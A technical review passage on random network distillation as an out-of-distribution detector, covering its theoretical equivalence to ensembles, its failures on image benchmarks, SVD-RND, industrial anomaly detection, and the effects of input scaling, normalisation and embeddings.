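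With this target, the expected squared error equals the posterior variance, without the factor of two. In the ReLU example with inputs at right angles, it is 1.95, compared with 1.85 for ordinary RND. The sign of the error also becomes useful, because if another network estimates the posterior mean for the real task, adding the error of one randomly chosen head to that estimate gives a random draw from that task's posterior. K heads provide up to K independent draws.

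These properties are useful for methods that need samples from a posterior, but they do not by themselves make a better detector. D'Angelo and Henning's examples showed that even an exact posterior can have low variance on unfamiliar inputs, and changing the prior from κ to Θ does not prevent this in general.

### From infinite to ordinary width

Zanger and colleagues checked both results on a small synthetic problem, using fully connected two-layer networks with SiLU activations (a smooth function similar to ReLU). They drew 10 training points and 5,000 test points from a three-dimensional standard normal distribution. Each training label was the sum of the point's three coordinates minus twice their product. They compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the errors of one RND network with 512 heads, and did the same for the Bayesian versions.

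The average squared difference between ensemble variance and RND error fell steeply as the networks got wider, and the trend was already visible at practical widths. The two quantities also became more closely correlated and closer in size on individual test points. Some difference would have remained even with infinitely wide networks, because each estimate has about 6% noise with 512 heads or models.

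The experiment tests the effect of width in conditions that otherwise suit the theory. Training used all 10 points at every step, and the data never changed. Zanger and colleagues name four ways in which practical systems depart from their assumptions:

- Real networks have finite width.
- They learn features, meaning that their gradients, and so their Θ, change during training.
- They usually train on small random batches, in steps that are not infinitely small.
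- In reinforcement learning, the data change as the agent explores.

The last of these matters less for a detector whose training data are fixed. Feature learning is a more serious problem, because an ensemble member adapts its features to the task, while an RND predictor adapts its features to a random function. The theory doesn't imply that the two will still generalise alike after that. Earlier studies found that neural tangent kernel theory can predict the behaviour of wide modern networks quite accurately, but Zanger and colleagues consider it an open question how far their equivalence applies to networks that learn features.

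The equivalence also assumes that the predictor, the target and the ensemble members all have the same architecture. Engineers often choose small networks for RND because they need little compute. Even in the infinite-width limit, the error of such a pair would match the disagreement among an ensemble of networks with that simple architecture, but not necessarily the disagreement among copies of the large classifier or robot policy that the detector is supposed to protect.

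### Shared blind spots

An ensemble's disagreement is low wherever its members extrapolate in the same way, whether or not they are right. For example, multiplying every input value of a ReLU network without biases by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Suppose several of these networks estimate the distance to an obstacle from a photograph, and all of them correctly output 10 metres for one training image. If we halve every pixel value to make a darker copy, every network outputs 5 metres, so their disagreement is zero even though the correct distance is still 10 metres.

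The RND error is also zero on the darker copy if the predictor matches the target on the original image, because both outputs are halved. This holds at any width and for any number of heads. Biases would break the exact proportionality, but the example shows how a shared architecture can make networks agree on inputs far from the training data. Comparing RND with an ensemble would not reveal this kind of failure, since the RND error and the ensemble disagreement would both be low.

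V(x), like the posterior variance, does not depend on the labels, so an infinitely wide ensemble disagrees by the same amount whatever task it has learned. An ensemble trained to estimate distances from a set of photographs would have the same variance on a new photograph as one trained to estimate temperatures from the same set, even if one task is much easier to learn.

RND doesn't use the task labels at any width, whereas ensemble disagreement is independent of them only in the infinite-width limit. At ordinary widths, the labels affect which features the ensemble members learn, and so can affect where the members disagree. The two methods should therefore match least when the ensemble's features have adapted most to the task. In that case, the ensemble's variance may be a better guide than RND error to what the task model has not learned, but the infinite-width theorem cannot show whether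 it is.

### Related single-model estimators

Zanger's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents the analysis of RND and two new estimators based on the same theory. Contextual similarity distillation calculates an ensemble's variance directly, and universal value-function uncertainties extend RND to long-term consequences.

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) starts from the variance of the Bayesian ensemble, Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x). The subtracted term is what a wide network whose outputs start at zero would output at x after training, if the label for each training input were its similarity to x. In the earlier example with a similarity of 0.9, the single training input gets the label 0.9. The trained network then outputs 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at x, and subtracting this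 from 1 gives 0.19, the correct variance. The method uses no ensemble or random target, so the result has no noise from a limited number of heads.

Training a new network for every query would be too slow, so the practical version trains one network that takes the query as a second input and must generalise to new queries. This adds approximation errors, because learning about one query can interfere with what the network has learned about another. To save time, the method also computes similarities from only the final layer's gradients.

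The image test in this paper gives some evidence about RND and ensembles at ordinary width. The researchers trained on one of four sets of small greyscale images of digits, clothing, Japanese characters or letters. They measured how well each method separated new images of that kind from the other three sets and from distorted versions of the training set. Average AUROC was 94.4% for RND, 92.3% for an ensemble of three networks, 94.0% for an ensemble of fifteen and 96.6% for contextual similarity distillation.

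RND did about as well as the larger ensemble, as the theory would lead us to expect. But two detectors can have the same AUROC and still make different mistakes, so this is only weak evidence that their scores agree on individual inputs. The new method's best result, 98.6%, came from a version trained on unlabelled images from the test distribution, so that result does not show how well the method detects kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

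The other estimator deals with a limitation of RND in reinforcement learning. A familiar situation can still lead somewhere unfamiliar, depending on what the agent does next. An agent's value function predicts its total future reward from a given state and action under a given policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount γ below 1. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, estimate the uncertainty of this prediction. They keep the random target g but train the predictor on an artificial reward,

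$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. With this reward, g is exactly the value function the predictor should learn. The predictor learns as a value network does, by making its output at each step agree with the reward plus γ times its own output at the next step.

Suppose the recorded data show an agent always taking action a as it passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃, and we want to evaluate a policy that switches to action b in s₃. The data contain no example of b, so the predictor keeps some random error e for b in s₃. If the values are stored in a table, the update rule passes an error of γe back to s₂ and γ²e back to s₁. With γ = 0.7, the squared errors are 0.49e² in s₂ and 0.24e² in s₁. Ordinary RND would give zero error for action a in both states, since both state-action pairs are in the data.

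In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions, and M heads again match M + 1 networks. The researchers tested the method on a task in which an agent must walk to a door of a given colour. The recorded behaviour was expert except for systematic failures, such as never opening doors on the north wall. At the start of each episode, the agent could reject the colours it was most uncertain about, then had to attempt one of the others.

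On the largest grids, the average return was 6.72 for the new method, 6.53 for an ensemble of 35 networks and 4.64 for an ensemble of three. An agent that rejected colours at random scored 3.39. The standard RND agent scored 2.25 and did worse than random rejection at all six grid sizes. A version of RND with an additional prior term scored 5.64.

The researchers designed the task so that novelty alone would not be enough. Most combinations of grid and door colour were in the data, including many where the recorded behaviour failed, so a familiar starting position did not mean the agent could reach the door. The new method's performance also changed with network width much as the ensembles' did. This suggests that it can work at ordinary width, although the test measured decision quality and did not check whether the error equalled the ensemble variance.

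## Tests on image datasets

Researchers can test RND as a detector more directly on photographs, because they know exactly which images the predictor trained on. They train the predictor on one dataset and check whether its error is higher on images from another. AUROCs for plain RND range from above 90% to below 10%.

### Early successes

In the first of these tests, Burda and colleagues trained a network on MNIST zeros mixed with a second digit, and the error on the second digit fell as its share of the training data grew. The zeros stood for game states that an agent has visited many times, and the second digit for states it has rarely visited. But Burda and colleagues did not compare the errors on the second digit with the errors on new zeros, so the experiment gives no detection rate.

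MNIST is also an easy dataset. *Benchmarking deep networks for out-of-distribution detection* (Cottier, 2020) left it out because its images are greyscale and mostly empty, and because results on it often don't carry over to other data. RND's good result in the test of contextual similarity distillation also came from small greyscale images.

Ciosek and colleagues trained RND, which they called "random priors", on colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10 classes that they had left out of training and from SVHN, a dataset of close-up photographs of house numbers. RND separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles did.

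Cottier tested random priors again in a master's thesis supervised by one of RND's inventors, and got very different results. Cottier trained each detector on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, chosen at random. The familiar test images were new photographs from those five classes. The average AUROC was 50.3% on six unfamiliar datasets, no better than guessing, and 45.2% on the five classes left out of training. A classifier's confidence scored 88.4% and 82.9% on the same two tasks.

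To find out why, Cottier plotted the errors on the datasets that Ciosek and colleagues had used, with five pairs of networks. The errors were far lower on the training images than on any other images. Errors on new photographs of the familiar classes fell in much the same range as errors on house numbers and unfamiliar classes. The detector had learned to recognise its particular training images and treated almost everything else as new.

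A test that takes its familiar images from the training set would therefore make RND look excellent. When a detector is in use, even familiar scenes produce new images, since a robot's camera never records exactly the same frame twice. Cottier concluded that random priors are too conservative for practical OOD detection, though they may be useful for other kinds of uncertainty estimation.

Memorising the training images would explain an AUROC near 50%, but some of Cottier's results were much further from it:

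| Unfamiliar images | RND | Classifier's confidence | Gaussian fitted to raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.7% | 91.6% | 1.4% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 51.0% | 86.1% | 47.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 58.0% | 90.2% | 79.9% |
| Textures | 42.9% | 88.5% | 58.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.5% | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| Noise made only of −1s and 1s | 98.6% | 84.9% | 100.0% |

RND usually gave images of house numbers a lower error than new photographs of the classes it had trained on, wrongly marking the house numbers as more familiar. It detected one kind of random noise almost perfectly but ranked another as more familiar than real photographs. A simple statistical model of pixel values (last column) also ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 photographs almost every time.

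### Foreign images that score as familiar

Choi and Chung had found this reversal a year earlier, in a larger set of tests. Their target was most of ResNet34, a standard image network, and their predictor had the same structure plus two more blocks of layers. They trained on 50,000 images at a time and resized all images to 32 × 32 pixels. The familiar test images were photographs held out of training, so memorised training images cannot explain the results.

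Plain RND was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. It flagged 76.2% of images from LSUN, which contains scenes such as classrooms and bridges, and 73.6% from TinyImageNet, which contains 200 classes of object (these rates are the TNR at 95% TPR). It flagged only 0.8% of the house numbers in SVHN, a lower rate than for the familiar photographs. With TinyImageNet as the training set, it failed on all three unfamiliar datasets, flagging 0.1% of images from SVHN, 0.1% from CIFAR-10 and 0.3% from CIFAR-100.

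CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet appear in these tests in both roles, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of the images themselves. When the predictor had trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet was 92.3%, so a TinyImageNet photograph had the higher error in 92.3% of pairs. When the predictor had trained on TinyImageNet instead, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was 18.4%. In other words, the TinyImageNet photograph still had the higher error in 81.6% of pairs. The same calculation works for LSUN:

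| Comparison | After training on CIFAR-10 | After training on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet image has a higher error than CIFAR-10 image | 92.3% | 81.6% |
| LSUN image has a higher error than CIFAR-10 image | 94.1% | 57.0% |

Training moved the error in the right direction, but TinyImageNet photographs were so much harder to copy than CIFAR-10 photographs that 50,000 training examples could not reverse the order. The 92.3% therefore no longer looks like a success of novelty detection once the datasets are swapped. The MNIST experiment could not rule out that an image's difficulty can outweigh its familiarity, because it only compared errors on the same digit.

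Resizing may have contributed to the difference. CIFAR-10 images are already 32 pixels wide, but those in the other two datasets are larger and have to be shrunk, which can change how sharp they look. When Cottier tested the Gaussian pixel model on CIFAR-10, its average precision, another measure that covers all thresholds, was 40.1% with one common resizing method and 76.6% with another. Cottier then resized unfamiliar images the way the makers of CIFAR-10 probably had. With this resizing, RND's AUROC on LSUN was 58.0%, compared with 94.1% in Choi and Chung's study. The two studies also used different networks and training classes, so resizing is only one possible reason for the gap.

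### Blurred copies of familiar images

Choi and Chung suspected that images with little fine detail get low errors. They tested this on blurred copies of CIFAR-10 photographs, which keep the original subject and layout.

They made the copies with the singular value decomposition. Each colour channel of an image is a grid of numbers, and the decomposition writes this grid as a sum of simple patterns:

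$$d=\sum_{t}\sigma_t\,u_t v_t^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots>0 .$$

Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers, and the singular value σₜ is its strength. The strongest patterns usually carry the broad layout, and the weakest carry fine detail. Dropping the K weakest patterns blurs the image. A 2 × 2 patch is enough to show the effect:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

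The patch has two patterns, with singular values of 8 and 2. Removing the weaker one preserves the patch's average brightness but removes the contrast between neighbouring pixels. A 32 × 32 channel has at most 32 patterns, and Choi and Chung dropped 28 of them in one test.

The average RND error was 5.63 × 10⁻⁵ on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 5.19 × 10⁻⁵ on their blurred copies, so blurring lowered the error by about 8% and made the images look more familiar. The blurred copies had the lower error throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

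Adding random noise to the photographs did not have this effect. Choi and Chung used noise at right angles to the image, with both treated as vectors. The average error barely changed when the noise was 5% as large as the image, but rose to 6.44 at 20%. This agrees with the idea that RND can detect added detail but not missing detail.

Because unfamiliar images can score too low, Choi and Chung tried flagging images whose error was far from the average training error in either direction. This hardly improved detection. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the detection rate for house numbers was still 0.8%, and with TinyImageNet it was below 1% on all three unfamiliar datasets. An unfamiliar image can have a low error that is still within the normal range for familiar images.

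### A second target for blurred images

Their successful repair, SVD-RND, changes the predictor's training so that a lack of detail causes a large error. It has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy of every training image by dropping its K weakest patterns.
2. Create two random target networks, g₀ for the originals and g₁ for the blurred copies.
3. Train a single predictor to match g₀ on the originals and g₁ on the copies.
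4. Score a new image by the predictor's squared distance from g₀ alone.

Writing D for the original images and D′ for the blurred ones, the training loss is

$$\sum_{x\in D}\|u(x)-g_0(x)\|^2+\sum_{x\in D'}\|u(x)-g_1(x)\|^2 .$$

On a blurred image the predictor now outputs something close to g₁(x), so the score is close to ‖g₁(x) − g₀(x)‖², which is large because the two targets have unrelated random weights. To reduce both parts of the loss, the predictor has to distinguish sharp images from blurred ones. It can then respond to a house number as it would to a blurred photograph, although there were no house numbers in its training data.

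For TinyImageNet and LSUN, Choi and Chung used two levels of blur and gave each its own target. The repair improved the detection rate on every pair of datasets:

| Training set | Unfamiliar sets, in order | TNR, plain RND | TNR, SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, LSUN, TinyImageNet | 0.8%, 76.2%, 73.6% | 96.9%, 95.6%, 95.2% |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 99.1%, 92.6%, 91.1% |
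| LSUN | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 1.2%, 3.4%, 7.5% | 99.5%, 62.1%, 61.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 6.7%, 23.1%, 25.3% | 99.9%, 89.7%, 89.7% |

SVD-RND's predictor also learned more about the content of the photographs than plain RND's did. Choi and Chung trained a linear classifier to predict the CIFAR-10 classes from the features in the predictor's fifteenth layer. Its accuracy was 55.6% with features from SVD-RND, 42.1% with those from plain RND and 36.6% with those from an untrained network. The plain predictor had evidently learned little about the subject of a photograph by copying a random network.

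These detection rates are optimistic because Choi and Chung used test data to choose the strength of the blur. They tried several values of K and picked the best one using the first 1,000 images of the unfamiliar test sets. In real use, nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs in advance to tune the detector on.

They therefore tested a version that needs no unfamiliar images. It measures the detail in an image by the entropy of its singular values, scaled to add up to 1. In the 2 × 2 example, the scaled values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. Blurring leaves only one value, so the entropy falls to zero. This version sets the blur levels so that the average entropy of the copies rises in equal steps, starting at half the average for the training images. With four levels, the copies average 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of the training images' entropy.

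With CIFAR-10 as the training set, three blur levels gave detection rates of 94.4% on SVHN, 82.7% on LSUN and 83.6% on TinyImageNet. Four levels gave 94.1%, 95.4% and 95.9%, about as good as the tuned version. With TinyImageNet as the training set, four levels gave 95.4%, 88.0% and 84.2%, a few points below the tuned results. The repair therefore does not depend on tuning K, but the number of levels can change the detection rate by up to 14 points, and the rule does not specify that number.

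The choice of distortion matters even more. When Choi and Chung used a Gaussian blur with CIFAR-10, the detection rate on SVHN was only 47.4%, even though they had tuned that blur too. When the training set was CelebA, rotated copies gave rates of about 94% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because the faces in CelebA are almost always upright. But when the training set was CIFAR-10, rotated copies lowered the rate on LSUN from 76.2% to 24.6%. An engineer who picks a distortion is guessing how future inputs will differ from the training images, and a bad guess can make the detector worse than plain RND.

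### How the reversals fit the conservatism theorem

The conservatism theorem compares the expected error on an image with the posterior variance for the same image. A detector compares the errors on two different images, so the theorem does not rule out a low error on a house number.

Let s² be the posterior variance and q the extra error, which comes from the predictor's distance from the posterior mean. The expected error is s² + q for any image. For a familiar image x and an unfamiliar image z, the expected errors are in the right order only if

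$$s^2(z)+q(z)>s^2(x)+q(x).$$

Suppose the familiar image has a posterior variance of 0.02 and an extra error of 0.08, and the unfamiliar one has a variance of 0.04 and an extra error of 0.01. The expected errors are then 0.10 and 0.05, each above the image's variance, as the theorem requires. The variances are in the right order, but the detector rates the familiar image as less familiar than the other because it is harder to copy.

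According to the theorem about concentration, enough training data would bring the error on familiar images down to zero, which would solve half of this problem. Cottier's results suggest that CIFAR-10 is far too small for that, because the errors were much higher on new familiar images than on training images. Using more networks would not solve the problem either, because averaging over many random targets brings the score closer to s² + q, which gives the wrong answer in this example.

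The order can also be wrong because s² is low for the unfamiliar image. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for very wide networks that helps explain this. It is the formula for the variance V(x) of a wide ensemble, with κ replaced by k, the covariance of the random target's outputs.

The first term, k(x, x), is the variance of the target's output at x across its possible random weights. If this variance is small for some kind of image, a predictor can have a low error on those images without any relevant training. This can happen with low-contrast images because a network's outputs tend to shrink with its inputs. The other two terms describe how well the predictor extrapolates. If they cancel most of the first term, the error is low because the predictor accurately predicts the target's output far from its training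 data.

Jeong and colleagues use the term "overgeneralisation" for low errors on unfamiliar inputs. In a two-dimensional example, they trained the predictor on points around a circle. The error was high in some regions outside the circle, but in the empty middle it overlapped with the error on the circle. A detector based on this error would flag some inputs outside the circle but miss equally unfamiliar ones inside it.

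They also write down what a detector would need instead of conservatism. Let ρ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training input. There must be two distances r₁ < r₂ and two error levels ε < γ such that

$$\rho(x)\le r_1\Rightarrow \text{error}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \rho(x)\ge r_2\Rightarrow \text{error}\ge\gamma .$$

This condition sets an upper limit on the error for familiar inputs and a lower limit on the error for unfamiliar ones, so a threshold between ε and γ separates them. Conservatism provides only a lower limit, which varies by input and may be close to zero. The condition also depends on a suitable measure of distance, which is hard to choose for photographs.

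Jeong and colleagues replace the random network with random cosine waves, whose variance is the same at every input. This removes the advantage that the first term gives some images. They tested this change in reinforcement learning, so their results do not show whether it would correct the order for house numbers.

SVD-RND keeps the same target for familiar images but trains the predictor on a second target for blurred images. The two targets are independent, so training on the second gives the predictor no information about g₀, and the error is still conservative. Training on the second target pulls the predictor away from the posterior mean on blurred images, which makes q large there. The improved detection comes from this deliberately added error, not from the posterior variance.

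### Industrial inspection in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on image anomalies concerns defects in manufactured objects, with detectors trained only on photographs of good ones. Like RND, many of these detectors use the error one network makes in copying another, but the network being copied is not random. *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the features that a frozen "teacher" network produces for normal images. The teacher has already been trained on a large collection of images. A difference between the two networks' features on a new image suggests a defect.

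Pretraining makes the teacher's outputs more meaningful than those of a random network, but the student can still overgeneralise. According to the same paper, it may also reproduce the teacher's features on abnormal images. The remedies resemble SVD-RND. For example, the detector EfficientAD adds a penalty to the student's training to stop it from imitating the teacher on out-of-distribution images, as described in *ISP-AD* (2025).

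The main alternative drops the student and measures distances between features directly. PatchCore stores features from patches of normal images and compares each new patch with them. PaDiM fits a Gaussian distribution to the features at each position in the image, and AnomalyDINO applies the general approach to a newer pretrained network. These methods have no student that could overgeneralise, but they depend heavily on their features. In *ADPretrain* (2025), PatchCore marked many normal regions as defective when it used standard pretrained features, and located defects more accurately with features trained for anomaly detection.

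Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, tested a detector that sits between RND and these methods. PRISM has a fixed random network, like RND, but no predictor. It computes the random features z of a new image and measures how far they are from the average μ for normal images, relative to the usual spread Σ:

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

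The small constant λ keeps the matrix inverse stable. For images, PRISM calculates μ and Σ separately at each position. If a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal images, PRISM treats values of 4 and 16 as equally suspicious, whereas the RND error might be low for the value of 4 because the outputs are small. PRISM also rescales the features within each image, so low contrast alone should not make an image look normal.

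PRISM had an average AUROC of 90.4% for deciding whether an image contains a defect, across 27 types of object from two standard benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA. This is good evidence that random features can carry enough information to detect anomalies. It also suggests that some of RND's trouble on images comes from using a copying error to extract that information, although the photographs of house numbers and of defects are very different tests.

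Distance-based scores can also fail, because they help only if unfamiliar images are far away in the chosen features. The Gaussian pixel model in Cottier's benchmark measures how far an image is from the average relative to the usual spread, and its AUROC on house numbers was 1.4%.

None of this directly ranks RND against PatchCore or its relatives. Yi and colleagues' review of random networks for anomaly detection discusses methods that compute distances or similar scores from random features, but not RND. Industrial inspection still uses the copying error, with a pretrained teacher in place of the random target, alongside detectors that need no copying.

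Results from inspection may not apply to the kind of task in which RND failed. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) distinguishes defects from semantic anomalies, which are images that look normal but show the wrong kind of thing. It describes earlier student–teacher detectors as less suited to semantic anomalies, and detectors designed for semantic anomalies as poor at finding defects. Results on medical images may also differ. Cottier points to a 2020 study by Cao and colleagues that repeated a benchmark of detectors with medical images and found that the detectors ranked in roughly the reverse order.

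## Effects of input scale and of the choice of features

The low errors on blurred photographs suggested that a plain image can score as familiar just because it contains little detail. The RND error depends on the size of the numbers that go into the two networks, which may partly explain this. A change of contrast or units can therefore change the score without making the input more or less familiar.

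### How the error grows with the input

The example of the darkened obstacle photograph used the fact that, in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. This holds because every result of a layer's weight matrix W grows by the factor c and none changes sign, so

$$\max(0,\,W(cx))=c\,\max(0,\,Wx).$$

The next layer receives c times its earlier input, and the factor carries through to the output. If the target g and the predictor u are both networks of this kind, the RND error satisfies

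$$\epsilon^2(cx)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(c\,u_k(x)-c\,g_k(x)\bigr)^2=c^2\,\epsilon^2(x).$$

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, with 0 as mid-grey. Halving every value halves the contrast and quarters the score, before, during and after training, for any training data. If the threshold is 0.05, a familiar photograph that scores 0.04 passes, and an unfamiliar one that scores 0.12 is flagged. But a half-contrast copy of the unfamiliar photograph scores 0.03 and passes, and a copy of the familiar one with twice the contrast scores 0.16 and is wrongly flagged.

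The choice of units has the same effect. In the linear example with inputs (a, b), the error was (v₂ − w₂)²b². If b is a distance and an engineer records it in millimetres instead of metres, the error becomes a million times larger. When an input combines several sensors, the sensor with the largest values can account for most of the score.

Biases make the rule less accurate, mostly for small inputs. Suppose the outputs of a trained predictor and its target differ by 0.3x + 0.1, where the 0.1 comes from their biases. Halving x from 20 to 10 cuts the squared error to 26% of its original value, which is close to a quarter. Halving x from 2 to 1 cuts it only to 33%, and as x approaches zero the squared error approaches 0.01. Römer and colleagues use leaky ReLU activations in their target, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. Leaky ReLUs also preserve the factor c, so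 the rule applies to that target except for the effect of any biases.

Normalisation layers inside the networks can have a stronger effect. Layer normalisation rescales the activations for each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it follows a first layer without biases, the factor c cancels almost completely, so contrast hardly affects the score. Once the network is in use, batch normalisation normally uses fixed averages from training. It then acts like an extra set of weights and biases, and the score still depends on contrast.

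### Normalising and clipping the inputs

Burda and colleagues call input normalisation crucial for RND. Without it, the frozen target's outputs may vary so little that they carry almost no information about the input. The remedy is to rescale each input value, such as a single pixel, by its own history:

$$\tilde x_j=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\,-5,\,5\right).$$

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the running mean and standard deviation of that value, and clipping replaces anything outside −5 to 5 with the nearer limit. Burda and colleagues initialise μⱼ and σⱼ by letting an agent act at random for a short time before training. Both RND networks receive the same normalised input, but the policy does not.

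Normalising each feature by its running mean and standard deviation removes the effect of units, because recording a feature in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its mean and standard deviation by 1,000 along with its values. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Super Mario Bros using only exploration bonuses, and compared this normalisation with the common practice of dividing pixel values by 255. With division by 255, the RND agents earned none of the game's reward, which the researchers used to measure exploration. Running normalisation greatly improved both RND and other bonuses that use random networks. The experiment did not test detection, but it fits the explanation that a random target needs inputs on a suitable scale.

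Contrast still affects the score after normalisation, because the scaling rule now applies to differences from the average input. In networks without biases, halving every pixel's difference from its average cuts an image's score to a quarter, provided that no value reaches the clipping limits. In these networks, the average input always has zero error, even if the training data contained nothing like it. For example, suppose a feature was −1 in half of the training inputs and 1 in the other half. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so normalisation leaves a new value of 0 unchanged. If all the other features are at their averages too, both networks output zero and the input gets the same score as a perfectly familiar one, although the feature was never 0 in training.

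Clipping also hides the size of large shifts. Suppose a feature had a standard deviation of 0.01 in training. A shift of 0.1 from its mean is 10 standard deviations, which clipping reduces to 5. Shifts of 0.05 and 100 also become 5, so the score cannot distinguish a slight miscalibration from a broken sensor. The benefit is that clipping limits how much a nearly constant feature can add to the error. In the linear example, a shift of 10 standard deviations would add 100 times as much as a shift of one, and clipping reduces this to 25 times.

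Clipping can make an unfamiliar input identical to a familiar one. For example, a force sensor on a robot's gripper might read 0 newtons in 99% of training frames and 1 newton in the rest. The mean is then 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.1, so a reading of 1 newton is roughly 10 standard deviations above the mean and is clipped to 5. A collision with a force of 100 newtons is also clipped to 5. If nothing else in the input differs, the collision gets the same score as an ordinary touch.

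A detector should also stop updating μⱼ and σⱼ when training ends. An exploring agent has to keep updating them because it keeps reaching new places. If a detector kept updating them while its camera's images slowly darkened, the average would shift with the images, and the normalised images might never look unusual.

The clipping range is easy to get wrong. The sample code in DI-engine's *RND*, a documentation page for an open-source reinforcement-learning library, clips values to between −5 and 5, but the page's table of settings lists default limits of 0 and 1. Those limits would change every value below the mean to 0 and every value more than one standard deviation above it to 1. For a normally distributed feature, this would erase the differences among about two-thirds of familiar values.

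### Rescaling the score

Many implementations also rescale the RND error itself, for a different purpose. Burda and colleagues divide the exploration bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's total bonus, to keep it at a similar size across games and stages of training. Yuan and colleagues tested eight bonuses and found that, with almost all of them, agents failed to explore without some such rescaling.

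Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change how a detector ranks inputs. Badly scaled inputs may put the prediction errors in the wrong order, and this division cannot correct that.

The ranking can change if errors for different inputs are rescaled differently. DI-engine subtracts the smallest error in each batch and divides by the batch's range, so the scores run from 0 to 1. Errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one batch become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do errors of 1, 2 and 3 in another. The order within each batch is preserved, but an error of 0.3 now outranks an error of 2. A detector that used this step would give some frame in every batch the highest possible score, even if all the frames were ordinary.

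### Raw inputs or embeddings

Normalisation treats all pixels alike, whether they show the object a robot has to grasp or the wall behind it. An alternative is to pass each image through a trained encoder h, keep the encoder frozen, and give its embedding to both networks:

$$\epsilon^2(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(u_k(h(x))-g_k(h(x))\bigr)^2 .$$

Römer and colleagues tried RND on raw camera images and on embeddings from the robot policy's own encoder. They report that the embeddings "performed significantly better" but give no figures for the raw images. They explain that an encoder trained together with the policy filters out details that do not affect the robot's actions. RND on raw images cannot distinguish such details from important ones, so harmless visual changes could cause false alarms.

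The other advantage they mention is that embeddings need less training data. In one of their tasks, a camera image contains 786,432 numbers and its embedding only 64. They trained on 50 successful runs, which would give about 1,550 observations at that task's average length of 31 steps. If the predictor were linear, 1,550 images could determine its behaviour in at most 1,550 of the 786,432 directions. New images of a familiar scene would usually differ from the training images in some of the remaining directions, so the predictor's errors on them would be high. This resembles the memorisation that Cottier found with CIFAR-10.

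The same observations could span all 64 dimensions of the embedding. A linear predictor trained on them would then match a linear target everywhere, and RND would detect no unfamiliar inputs. RND on a small embedding therefore depends on the networks being nonlinear.

The best input for RND may also vary between systems. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, gave RND the policy's image features, the robot's state and the policy's planned actions. When a detection method could use several combinations of inputs, they picked the combination that performed best. Römer and colleagues left actions out of RND's input and measured uncertainty about them separately.

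Raw pixels contain all the information in an image, but a detector may not be able to use it. In *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a detector that compared raw images with their nearest neighbours separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 54%, where chance is 50%. Cottier's RND detector also performed close to chance on CIFAR-100.

Using embeddings does not remove the problem of scale either. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied a detector that scores an image by how far its features are from the nearest class average, relative to the features' usual spread. In a strong ImageNet classifier, images with small feature values tended to get low scores and images with large ones high scores, whether or not the images were familiar. Black or single-colour images often produce small features, which helps explain why the detector misses them. Shrinking the features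 of unfamiliar images made detection worse, and enlarging them made it better.

Müller and Hein's remedy, dividing each feature vector by its length, consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. For RND without biases, the same step would remove the factor c² exactly, but it would also discard any useful information in the length.

### Feature collapse

If two inputs have the same embedding, they get the same RND error, because the target and predictor networks each receive the same values for both inputs. Extra output heads or a larger predictor cannot change this. The problem is usually called feature collapse, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes as an encoder mapping familiar and unfamiliar data to the same location.

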